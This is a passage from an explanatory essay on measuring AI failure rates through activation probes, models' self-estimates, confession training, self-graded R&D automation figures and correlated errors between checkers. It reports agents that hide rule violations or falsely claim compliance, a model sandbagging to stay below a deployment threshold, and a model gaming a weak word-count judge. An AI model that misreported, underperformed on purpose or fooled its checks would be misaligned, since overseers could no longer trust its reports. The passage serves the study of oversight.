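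The format of the questions may explain part of the difference. A model that guesses between two options will be right half the time, so a correct answer is weak evidence that it knew. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, avoided multiple-choice questions for this reason. They built an even simpler probe, which takes the average activations for questions that the model answered correctly, μ₁, and for those it answered incorrectly, μ₀. With w = μ₁ − μ₀ and μ halfway between the two averages, the score is

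(h − μ) · w / ‖w‖.

A high score places the question nearer to those that the model got right. The researchers trained this probe on trivia questions for six open models, then tested it on other kinds of question. For the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, the probe's AUROC was 0.83 on new trivia questions, 0.88 on naming the country a city is in, 0.71 on the birth years of notable people and 0.84 on simple arithmetic. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, it was 0.50, which is chance level. The probe did not score above about 0.60 on GSM8K for any of the six models.

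The activations did contain information about success on GSM8K, since probes trained on each dataset did reasonably well on that dataset. But success on trivia and success on word problems went with different patterns in the activations. The probe trained on trivia stayed near chance on GSM8K however many trivia questions the researchers used. A developer who validated it only on trivia, cities and birth years would have had no warning of this.

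Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also trained a predictor only on the text of the questions. It did better than the probe for five of the six models on new trivia questions, but the probe did better for all six on questions about cities, birth years and arithmetic. So an outsider may not need access to a model's internals to predict its failures on familiar kinds of question, and the advantage of using activations appears when the questions change. The probe also ranked questions better than the models' stated confidence did in 33 of 36 comparisons.

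The probe seems to detect something close to confidence. When a model replied "I don't know", the question usually had a very low score. Some wrong answers had very high scores, and many of these were near misses on birth years. Mistral 7B, for example, gave 1892 for the writer A. A. Milne, who was born in 1882. A probe that detects confidence will predict success whenever the model is confidently wrong.

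### Newer models reason for longer

Ashok and May found that probes worked better on larger models, as did Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues. This is encouraging for current systems, but these systems also write long chains of reasoning before they answer, which seems to make prediction harder. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with three levels of reasoning effort. Between the lowest and highest levels, the model's accuracy on mathematics rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64.

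Those AUROC figures are averages over three test sets, one of which has only 30 problems. At the highest level the model solved 93.3% of them, so a third of the average depends on how the probe ranked two failures. A test on nearly 3,000 competition problems gives better evidence for the same trend, with the rank correlation between the probe's predictions and the model's success rate falling from 0.58 to 0.40.

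One explanation is that longer reasoning leaves more of the outcome undecided when the model finishes reading the question. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that some of the information remains, but in a form that a linear probe can no longer use. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network raised the AUROC at the highest level from 0.64 to 0.76. But the neural network did much worse than the linear probe at predicting success rates, with a correlation of 0.11, so it is unclear how much of the loss a better probe could recover.

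The same activations predicted how difficult human students found a problem, with a correlation of 0.83 or more at every level of effort. The probes for the model's own success predicted its failures better than human difficulty did. A high correlation with human difficulty should not reassure a developer, because a capable model may solve many problems that people find hard and fail on some that they find easy.

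Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test whether a probe trained on mathematics works on code. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, looked for features that remain predictive when the type of input changes. They identified the internal variables that cause a model to produce its answer and used them to predict whether the answer was correct. On unfamiliar inputs, these variables worked better than features chosen without regard to their causal role. The method requires knowing how the model performs the task, and nobody knows this in enough detail for a coding assistant that edits files for an hour.

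### From flags to a failure rate

Suppose the probe flags a share q of the runs drawn from D. Some of these are failures that it caught, and the rest are false alarms:

q = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR.

Solving for p gives

p = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Epidemiologists make the same correction when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is.

Suppose the probe catches 80% of the assistant's false reports and flags 5% of its accurate ones, and the true failure rate is 1%. It flags 0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 5.75% of all runs. That is nearly six times the true rate, but correcting for the probe's error rates gives (0.0575 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) = 1%.

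Suppose an update to the assistant changes how it fails. The failure rate is still 1%, but the probe catches only 30% of the new kind of false report, so it flags 0.01 × 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 5.25% of runs. The developer, still using the old TPR of 80%, estimates the failure rate as 0.0025/0.75, or about 0.33%. The estimate has fallen by two-thirds although the assistant is no more reliable. The developer can't detect the mistake from the flags alone, because an assistant that really had improved would produce the same flag rate.

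A drop like this is realistic. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) trained probes for three models on plainly worded harmful and harmless prompts. The probes caught most of the plainly worded harmful prompts but missed many jailbreaks. They also flagged some harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, so a shift in the inputs can change the false positive rate as well.

When failures are rare, errors in the FPR distort the estimate more than errors in the TPR. In the first example, if the true FPR rose to 6% while the correction still assumed 5%, the estimate would rise from 1% to 2.3%. If the true FPR fell to 4%, the estimate would be negative. False alarms outnumber the failures caught by about six to one, so a small change in the FPR can change the number of false alarms by more than the number of failures caught.

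To estimate a failure rate of 1% with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, the developer would need more than 80,000 labelled successes to measure the FPR, even if it knew the TPR exactly and had unlimited unlabelled runs. Counting failures directly gives the same precision with about 10,000 labelled runs, so using this probe for a single estimate would waste labels. The probe becomes worthwhile if the same TPR and FPR apply to many later estimates, such as one for each customer, or if false alarms are much rarer. With an FPR of 0.1%, about 1,500 labelled successes would be enough, plus some labelled failures to measure the TPR.

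Another option is to average the scores without applying a threshold. Lugoloobi and colleagues adjust their scores on validation data to serve as probabilities, and if the scores are calibrated on D, their average is p. However, the adjusted scores depend on the share of failures in the validation data. If someone collects as many failures as successes to give the probe enough to learn from, the average will be too high for an assistant that fails 1% of the time.

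### What the activations leave out

A probe is more independent of the studied model than a self-prediction is, because its labels come from outside the model and the developer fits its weights to those labels. But it still depends on the model's activations, which are its only input.

If failures and successes produced the same activations, the probe would flag the same share of each, so TPR would equal FPR and the formula would divide by zero. It is more dangerous if only one kind of failure produces the same activations as successes, while the probe detects other kinds well. The probe flags this kind only as often as it flags successes, so the formula counts these failures as successes. If they make up half of all failures and were absent from the labelled runs, the estimate will be half the true rate. If the labelled runs had included them in the right proportion, the measured TPR would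 have been lower and the formula would have corrected for them.

Activations may contain no trace of a failure because its cause hasn't happened yet. When the assistant finishes reading a task, its activations can't show that a server will be slow and the tests will time out, although they may show that this is the kind of project where that often happens. A probe applied later, when the log is available, has a better chance of detecting the failure. But if the assistant mistakes a failed check in the log for a passed one, its activations may look much as they do after a real success. A predictor that works from the log itself doesn't depend on the assistant's reading of it. The probe can miss failures in both of these ways without the model changing its own activations to evade it, which would be a further problem.

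A probe can perform poorly even when the activations contain a trace of the failure. The probe may be too simple, as with GPT-OSS-20B, or it may use the wrong token. Doda found that evidence of a jailbreak can be spread over earlier parts of the prompt, where a probe on the last token misses it. There may also be too little data to train the probe. Di Cicco also wanted to know whether activations change in a recognisable way when a model successfully repairs its code, but Qwen3-4B repaired its code on the next attempt for only 14 of the 266 problems it had failed at first. Fourteen examples are too few to determine a direction in 2,560 dimensions, and Di Cicco drew no conclusion.

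### Why rare failures are hard to learn

In Di Cicco's experiment the rare event was a success, but rare failures cause the same difficulty. A probe needs few examples when failures are common. The probes of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did well with only 160 questions, and Ashok and May's often needed fewer than 1,000, but those datasets contained plenty of errors. If a probe needs 80 failures and the assistant fails once in 10,000 tasks, the developer will have to run and label about 800,000 tasks.

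More unlabelled data does not solve this. Some researchers use *sparse autoencoders*, which learn to break activations down into simpler features without labels. ARC points out that if catastrophic inputs are rare, the training data will probably contain none, so the autoencoder may never learn the features that distinguish them. For example, a feature for lethality might help identify catastrophes but be almost useless for describing ordinary activations.

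A developer can also produce failures on purpose, by instructing the assistant to file false reports or by setting up situations that make false reports more likely. This provides as many training examples as needed, but they may differ from the failures that occur in use. The probe might learn to detect the instruction to lie instead of the false report. Like any method that generalises from examples, a probe relies on new failures resembling the ones it was trained on. Mechanistic estimators are meant to avoid this assumption.

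Checking that assumption requires real failures. With 30 failures, the developer can measure a TPR of 80% with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. But if the assistant fails once in 100,000 tasks, finding 30 failures by random sampling takes about three million labelled runs. With that many labelled runs, the developer could count the failures directly and wouldn't need the probe.

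## Can a model state its own failure rate?

Anyone who can send a model a message can ask it to estimate its own failure rate, whereas training a probe requires labelled failures and access to the model's activations. The meaning of the estimate depends on the question asked.

### Four different requests

Before the coding assistant starts a task, a developer could ask it how likely it is to succeed. After it finishes, the developer could ask how likely the work is to be correct and whether the assistant broke any instructions. The developer could also describe a month's tasks and ask what share of them the assistant will get wrong.

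Only the request about a month's tasks is about the failure rate p itself. A forecast for one task estimates 1 − r(x), the chance of success on that input, and the average forecast over tasks drawn from D estimates 1 − p. Questions asked after the work save less than forecasts do, because the assistant has already run and its answer can save only a person's check of the result. A report of a broken rule differs from a probability of success, because an assistant can break a rule and still produce code that passes every test.

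*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Anthropic, 2022) is an early study of whether models can estimate the probability that a single answer is correct. The researchers had a model propose an answer and then give the probability that it was true. They also trained models to predict "P(IK)", the probability that "I know" the answer, before proposing one. Larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in the right format, but P(IK) was less well calibrated on new kinds of task.

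Today's coding agents may take dozens of steps to finish a task. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) therefore ask agents for the "probability that I succeed", which depends on a whole sequence of edits and commands.

### Scoring a stated probability

A common measure of such forecasts is the *Brier score*. If the model states a probability q of success, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the score for that task is (q − y)². The Brier score is the average over all tasks. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the true chance of success is r, the expected score is

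(q − r)² + r(1 − r),

which is lowest when q = r. A forecaster therefore gains nothing, on average, by exaggerating.

Suppose the assistant attempts ten tasks and succeeds at four. If it states a 90% chance of success for every task, its Brier score is (4 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.81)/10 = 0.49. If it states 40% every time, the score is 0.24. It is then perfectly calibrated on these tasks, but its forecasts don't help the developer decide which ones to check. If it instead states 60% for five tasks, of which three succeed, and 20% for the other five, of which one succeeds, it is still calibrated, and the score falls to 0.20 because the forecasts also separate easier tasks from harder ones.

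The Brier score is much less useful for rare failures. If the assistant files a false report once in 1,000 runs and always puts the chance of this at zero, it scores 0.001. Stating the correct chance would improve the score by only 0.000001. A good Brier score is therefore no evidence that a model can tell a rare failure from an impossible one.

### What coding agents predict

Kaddour and colleagues tested models that failed often enough for the score to be informative. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose solutions change 107 lines across about four files on average. One copy of a model attempted each task, and another copy estimated the chance of success. Before the attempt, the estimating copy could explore the project but not run or change any code. Afterwards, it could read the finished patch (the proposed code change) but still couldn't run the tests.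 In another version, the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

| Model | Actual success | Predicted before | Predicted after | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

After the attempt, Gemini estimated a 77% chance of success, which implies a failure rate of 23%. The true failure rate was 78%. Brier scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.77, so every model did worse with every method than always predicting 50%, which scores 0.25. The errors also leaned towards overconfidence. For tasks that failed, 62% of the predictions gave a chance of success of 70% or more, while for tasks that succeeded, only 11% gave a chance below 30%.

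Seeing the finished work did not clearly improve the estimates. All three models ranked tasks slightly better before the attempt than after it, although the differences were not statistically significant. On a task to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the estimating copy initially gave a 45% chance of success because the exact name of a setting would be hard to know without outside documentation. After reading the patch, it judged the logic sound and raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from what made the task difficult.

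Looking for bugs counteracts this to some extent. On a task about book identifiers, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line patch an 85% chance. The copy told to look for bugs gave it 25%, because it found that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out. That patch also failed. For Claude and Gemini, the instruction lowered confidence more on failed patches than on correct ones, though with so few tasks this may be chance. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered confidence equally on both, so it only corrected the average. Kaddour and colleagues corrected the average much better by fitting a curve from the model's stated probabilities to the actual results. The curve reduced the calibration error (the average gap between stated and observed success among predictions of similar confidence) from 0.42 to 0.01, while the bug-finding instruction reduced it to 0.30. But fitting the curve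 requires known results, and it doesn't change the ranking of the tasks.

GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini were both overconfident about their own patches and each other's, so a bias towards their own work does not seem to fully explain their overconfidence. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 percentage points above Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT-5.2-Codex's patches 19 points above its own.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found the same bias in a wider range of models. They asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to forecast their success on 1,140 short Python tasks, with hidden reasoning switched off so that the models couldn't solve a task before forecasting. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to succeed. Newer and larger models did not generally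 forecast better, but the more capable Claude models were less overconfident. Developers have since replaced most of the models in these two studies, and the Claude trend is a reason to repeat the tests on current ones.

The studies disagree about how a model's confidence changes during a long task. Barkan and colleagues asked ten models for a new estimate each time they used a tool, on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older set of software problems. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence usually fell. Claude Opus 4.5's confidence went from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was 10 points below its actual success rate. The prompt may explain some of the fall, since it asked the model to consider whether the agent showed "signs of confusion".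 Confidence also fell about as much on tasks that ended in success, so the fall was a poor warning of failure.

### Why the stated rate may be wrong

A model keeps no record of its own runs. A developer can look up how many of last month's tasks failed, but the model begins each conversation with the same weights and has no information about how earlier tasks ended unless someone provides it. Training responds to failures by changing the weights to make success more likely, which doesn't require storing the proportion of attempts that failed.

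A model learns from text written before it existed, so any models described in that text are earlier ones. If a model relied on those descriptions to judge its ability, it should usually underestimate itself, since earlier models were weaker. Coding agents overestimate themselves, so outdated text is unlikely to be the main cause of their error. It could matter more for questions about conduct, where the models Blandfort and Pawar tested seemed to describe AI assistants in general.

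Training can also raise stated confidence directly. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) notes that some training datasets reward a confident guess more than an honest admission of uncertainty. A model trained on them may learn to sound sure even when it is unlikely to be right.

A model's statements about its knowledge can even depend on how a question is phrased. In an example from *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), a model correctly named lignite as the brown, fibrous type of coal, but said it didn't know when "Do you know the answer?" came before the same question. On another question, it said it didn't know when asked directly but gave a detailed, wrong answer to the "do you know" version. Further training made the model's responses consistent in both examples. Training can therefore improve a model's statements about itself as well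 as distort them, and a developer can only tell which has happened by comparing the statements with results.

### Does showing the model its past results help?

A developer might make up for the lack of a record by putting the model's past results into the conversation. Barkan and colleagues tested this by offering models a series of nine contracts, each to solve one programming task. Success earned $1, failure cost $1, and the model could decline. They chose tasks that the model had an even chance of solving. After each contract it accepted, the model learned whether it had succeeded, and its earlier attempts and their outcomes stayed in the conversation. They ran 512 such series.

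By the ninth contract, every model still predicted an average success rate above 50%. Someone who ignored the tasks and repeated the share of past successes would have come close to the right average. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its predictions or its decisions, and its expected profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts, which raised its profit, but its predicted success rate fell much less than its acceptance rate. It did not get better at telling which tasks it could solve. Barkan and colleagues attribute its profit to caution, since a small drop in confidence made it turn down many more contracts.

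Supplying past results also helped only modestly in Blandfort and Pawar's tests of conduct, which limits what a developer can gain from doing so. If the past tasks are a random sample from D, the developer can estimate the failure rate by dividing failures by attempts, without asking the model. The model would add something if it could use those results to tell which new tasks are risky, but in most of the models that Barkan and colleagues tested, this ability improved only a little or got worse.

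### Reports of broken rules

An agent that has just broken a rule can report it without forecasting anything, because it can see the record of its work and, in many cases, its own reasoning about the rule. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined 467 episodes in which agents from five models cheated on a programming specification. In 97% of them, the agent's reasoning showed that it recognised the conflict, so it had the information needed for an accurate report. Yet only 55% of the final reports mentioned, even partly, what the agent had done.

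Models also differ in how often they disclose their violations, which can distort comparisons between them. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) measures how often persistent agents break rules in realistic work settings. In a sample of 20 violations by each model, Gemma 4 31B disclosed nine and Gemma 4 26B disclosed one. In 12 cases, the smaller model falsely reported that it had complied. If it broke rules three times as often as the larger one and kept disclosing at that rate, it would still report only a third as many violations. A developer relying on these reports would then choose the model that broke more rules. The problem may be common, because models with more violations tended to disclose a smaller share of them.

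These were ordinary final reports, which developers train models to write as part of doing the task well. OpenAI tried to separate honesty from the other aims of training. It trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a *confession* after its main answer. A message prompts the model to list every instruction the answer should have satisfied, assess whether it satisfied each one, and note any uncertainties. During training, another model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the main answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting that it cheated.

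Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why this might work even if the judge is easy to fool. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing, while a cheat has a 50% chance of fooling the judge, so cheating earns more reward. A false confession might also fool the judge half the time. But a model that has cheated can show how it did so, and if this convinces the judge more than half the time, an honest confession earns more than a false one.

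OpenAI tested this with a judge that was bad at counting words. The model had to alternate between sentences of 12 and 18 words, and it learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences regardless of their actual length. During training, the judge became worse at detecting these failures in the main answers. The same weak judge also graded the confessions, but they improved until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

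### How many violations do confessions miss?

OpenAI puts the average probability of a false negative, in which the model breaks an instruction and then does not confess, at 4.4% across evaluations designed to provoke misbehaviour. By that definition, the figure is a share of all runs, including those in which the model broke no instruction, so the share of violations that went unconfessed must be higher.

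If the model committed a violation in half the runs, an unconfessed violation in 4.4% of runs would mean that it failed to confess 8.8% of its violations. If it committed one in a tenth of the runs, that share would be 44%. OpenAI states that the model was very likely to confess when it misbehaved, which makes 44% implausible as an overall average. The difference between the share of runs and the share of violations matters more in ordinary use. Suppose a model fails to confess 10% of its violations, and violations occur in 1% of runs. Then only 0.1% of runs contain an unconfessed violation, which looks much better than 4.4% even if the model is no more honest.

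Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after training, using a newer version of the method. When a model had misbehaved, training made it much more likely to report that it had failed an objective because of the behaviour, rather than that it was unsure whether the behaviour had occurred. Training changed little when the model had behaved well, since its reports already tended to be correct.

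The results got worse on one evaluation, which tested *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming. The model had read that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment. In most of the apparent misses, it admitted submitting wrong answers but did not say it had done so to stay below the limit. These confessions count as misses only if the evaluator wants to know why the model submitted wrong answers.

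Elsewhere, almost all the misses occurred when the model was confused about an instruction or had not noticed a mistake. Confessions therefore seem better suited to counting deliberate shortcuts than honest errors. A coding assistant that knowingly skipped the tests might confess it, but one that misread a summary as proof that a check had found no problems would repeat the mistake in its confession.

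The argument that honesty is easier also holds better for admissions than for denials. The judge can verify an admission by checking one stated fault, but to verify a denial, it must check the whole answer, which may be as hard as judging the original task. Training might then reward false denials of faults that the judge is unlikely to find. Barak and colleagues also acknowledge that a model might answer honestly about the rules it is asked to assess but leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

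The researchers studying confession training think it may help that the confessing model has the same weights as the model that did the work and can draw on its earlier internal computations. They have not yet tested how much this helps, for example by comparing a model's confessions about its own work with confessions about another model's. Because the weights are shared, confession training could also alter the behaviour a developer wants to measure. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporter in a small set of additional weights, which are switched off while the model does its main work.

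### A developer's use of its own model's ratings

Developers have begun to publish figures that depend on a model's assessment of its own work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. The figure comes from the R&D Automation Index, introduced in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index measures a share of work rather than a failure rate, but it raises the same difficulty because Claude made the ratings.

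The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026, including Slack messages, and organised them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude grader rated the degree of automation.

The ratings run from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction, while at AL4, called "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision. More than 90% of the work was rated AL3 or above, so the 26% share led by Claude depends heavily on where the grader draws the line between AL3 and AL4. Suppose the grader rated a tenth of the true AL3 work as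 AL4 and made no mistakes in the other direction. The true share would then be about 19%.

It isn't clear which way any error would go. Coding agents overestimate their chance of success, but this doesn't show that Claude overestimates its part in a project. Anthropic reports that the share was below 1% in February 2026. A small, constant bias could not explain the rise to 26%, although it could make either figure wrong.

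*Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, in Business Today, reports that the company acknowledges there are no standard methods for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk. Anthropic also announced that it intends to give evaluators from several independent organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors, and to have them monitor measures such as the index.

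METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that a survey of model use provided little evidence about overall risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to similar surveys.

Outside evaluators can disagree with the developer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public can check only part of the evidence behind such judgements. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic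 redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

As a safeguard, the index uses one Claude model to investigate a task and a separate one to grade it. The grader may catch the investigator's oversights. But if both models tend to mistake a person's close direction for light supervision, the grader will confirm the error.

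## When do the estimator and the model share blind spots?

An estimator that closely resembles the studied model is likely to predict the model's behaviour well, because the two tend to behave in the same ways and make the same mistakes. But the resemblance makes the estimator worse at judging whether the model's output is wrong, because whatever led the model into an error will tend to make the estimator accept that error as correct.

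### Predicting an output and judging it

In one of the sessions that Yang and colleagues studied, a coding agent took a code checker's summary line as proof that the check had found no errors, and reported "All clean". Suppose a developer asks a copy of that agent what it would report after seeing such a summary. The copy misreads the summary in the same way and correctly predicts "All clean". If the developer then asks whether that report would be accurate, the copy wrongly says yes because of the same misreading.

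Even a perfect self-simulation, which would predict every output, would approve every error if the model judged its outputs by the same reasoning.

Whether an evaluator needs a prediction or a judgement depends on the test C that defines a failure. Sometimes the output alone settles C. A reply that opens with a refusal shows that the model refused, so estimating a refusal rate means predicting replies, and it helps if the estimator is similar to the model. But whether code contains a bug depends on what the program does when it runs. To estimate how often the model writes buggy code, the estimator needs to get something right that the model got wrong. Binder and colleagues tested properties such as the second letter of an answer, so the advantage they found for self-prediction is not evidence that a model can recognise its own mistakes.

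Some errors come from chance rather than a mistaken belief. A model picks its words partly at random, so it may type the wrong variable name on one run and the right one on the next. A copy that reads the code afresh has a fair chance of noticing the mistake. Blind-spot failures recur because they come from what the model has learned, and the same model is unlikely to notice them on another reading.

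### Why separately written programs fail together

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. For some critical systems, separate teams each write a program to the same specification, and the system compares the programs' outputs. The Airbus A310 used two such programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if they disagreed by too much. If the teams' errors were independent, two programs that each failed on one input in 1,000 would fail together on one in a million.

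Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this is too optimistic even if the teams never communicate. Let θ(x) be the probability that a program fails on input x, when the program is a random choice from all those that teams might write. For a given x, two independently written programs both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over inputs gives

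Pr[both fail] = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the rate that independence would imply. The second is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies across inputs. It is zero only if every input that occurs is equally hard. In practice some inputs are harder than others, so the programs fail together more often than independence implies. When one program fails, the input is probably hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

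Suppose θ is 0.2 on 5% of inputs and 0 on the rest. Each program then fails on 0.05 × 0.2 = 1% of inputs. If the failures were independent, both programs would fail together at a rate of 0.01² = 0.0001, but the true rate is 0.05 × 0.2² = 0.002, twenty times higher. When one program fails on an input, the other has a 20% chance of failing on it too, rather than 1%.

A developer who uses one model to check another can make the same mistake. If the assistant fails on 1% of tasks and the checker makes errors on 1% of tasks, the rate of undetected failures could be anything up to 1% of tasks, not necessarily one in 10,000. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of this research, concludes that engineers must measure the reliability of the combined system because they cannot calculate it from the reliability of its parts. They usually cannot measure θ either, since that would take many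 independently written programs for the same job.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

For an experiment reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program to decide, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million new inputs and compared the outputs with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

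The students' programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, more than one would have failed on about 126 of the million inputs. The actual number was 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two inputs eight programs failed.

The students made the same mistakes even though they came from different universities. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is unsafe when a computer rounds numbers. More than one remembered that three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is zero, but forgot that they also do if it is 180 degrees. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group wrote a program with several faults that also appeared in other students' programs.

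About half of all the faults occurred in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson offer several possible explanations. Some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. Testing may also remove the unusual faults first, leaving those that reflect common misconceptions. Testing could have a similar effect on AI models, because their developers also correct the failures their tests reveal.

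A second opinion can still help. *Modelling software design diversity* reports that, in the experiment, groups of three programs that decided by majority vote were on average ten times as reliable as single programs, although some groups were less reliable than some single programs. The experiment used small programs and a single problem, so the factor of ten may not hold elsewhere.

### Using deliberately different designs

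Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both programs come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed the two teams to use different methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function. The probability that both programs fail is then

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, in which case the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

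In the example above, suppose B also fails 20% of the time on 5% of inputs. If none of those inputs are hard for A, the two programs never fail together. If half of them are, the joint failure rate is 0.025 × 0.2² = 0.001, ten times the rate if their failures were independent. The joint rate falls to the independent rate only when the overlap shrinks to a twentieth of the hard inputs. An estimator that differs somewhat from the studied model may therefore reduce joint failures even if its errors are still far from independent of the model's.

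Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how teams develop software would do little to reduce the faults behind correlated failures. By analogy, a new prompt or random seed probably won't make an estimator much more independent of the model. Different training data might help more, and a mechanistic estimator makes a different kind of error.

### How a blind spot distorts the reported rate

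Suppose the coding assistant fails on 2% of tasks. A checker reads all its work and reports the share that it finds faulty. It never raises a false alarm, but it misses 10% of random slips and 95% of blind-spot failures. If blind spots account for 30% of the failures, the reported rate is

2% × (0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.05) = 1.29%.

If they account for 60%, it is

2% × (0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.05) = 0.78%.

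The second figure is 40% lower than the first, although the assistant is no more reliable.

As with a probe, correcting for the checker's misses works only if the mix of failures stays the same. A correction that recovers the true rate of 2% in the first case gives 1.21% in the second.

Ordinary development can change the mix in this way, because training the assistant on the failures that the checker finds will mostly remove random slips. Suppose slips fall from 1.4% of tasks to 0.4%, while blind-spot failures stay at 0.6%. The true failure rate halves, from 2% to 1%, but the reported rate falls by 70%, from 1.29% to 0.39%, which exaggerates the improvement.

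### Estimating error from disagreement

A developer without labels could estimate a model's error rate by training it twice and counting how often the two copies disagree. If they give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, trained pairs of image classifiers on the same data with different sources of randomness, and found that the rate at which each pair disagreed on new images was close to the classifiers' actual error rate.

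They explained the match by calibration, applied to the whole group of copies that retraining could produce. Consider the yes-or-no questions to which a share s of the copies would answer yes. Two random copies disagree on such a question with probability 2s(1 − s). If the group is calibrated, yes is the right answer to a share s of these questions. A random copy then answers wrongly with probability

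s(1 − s) + (1 − s)s = 2s(1 − s),

where the first term covers questions whose right answer is yes and the second covers the others. The error rate equals the disagreement rate, and nobody has had to label anything.

Shared errors break this equality. For a yes-or-no question, the failure rate is half the disagreement rate plus the rate at which both copies fail, and joint failures are invisible without labels. In each of the following cases a copy fails on 1% of inputs:

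| How failures are spread | Both copies fail | Copies disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of failure on 5% of inputs | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| 50% chance of failure on 2% of inputs | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Certain failure on 1% of inputs | 1.0% | 0% |

Disagreement between copies gives the correct failure rate only in the middle row. In the last row, every copy has the same blind spot, so the copies always agree and the estimated failure rate is zero.

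Kirsch and Gal (2022) found in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that a group of copies can become less well calibrated as its members disagree more, which is when a developer most needs the estimate. The developer needs labels to check whether the group is still calibrated on new data, but the method's main attraction was that it didn't require any.

Knight and Leveson made a related objection to earlier software experiments, in which researchers assumed that an output was correct if two programs agreed on it. Errors common to both programs could go undetected. Repeated errors can also go undetected when someone asks a language model the same question ten times and treats consistent answers as correct.

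### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

Language models make shared errors easier to study, because researchers can give hundreds of them the same questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. They also used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong option when both answered wrongly.

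When two models both answered a Helm question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% at random.

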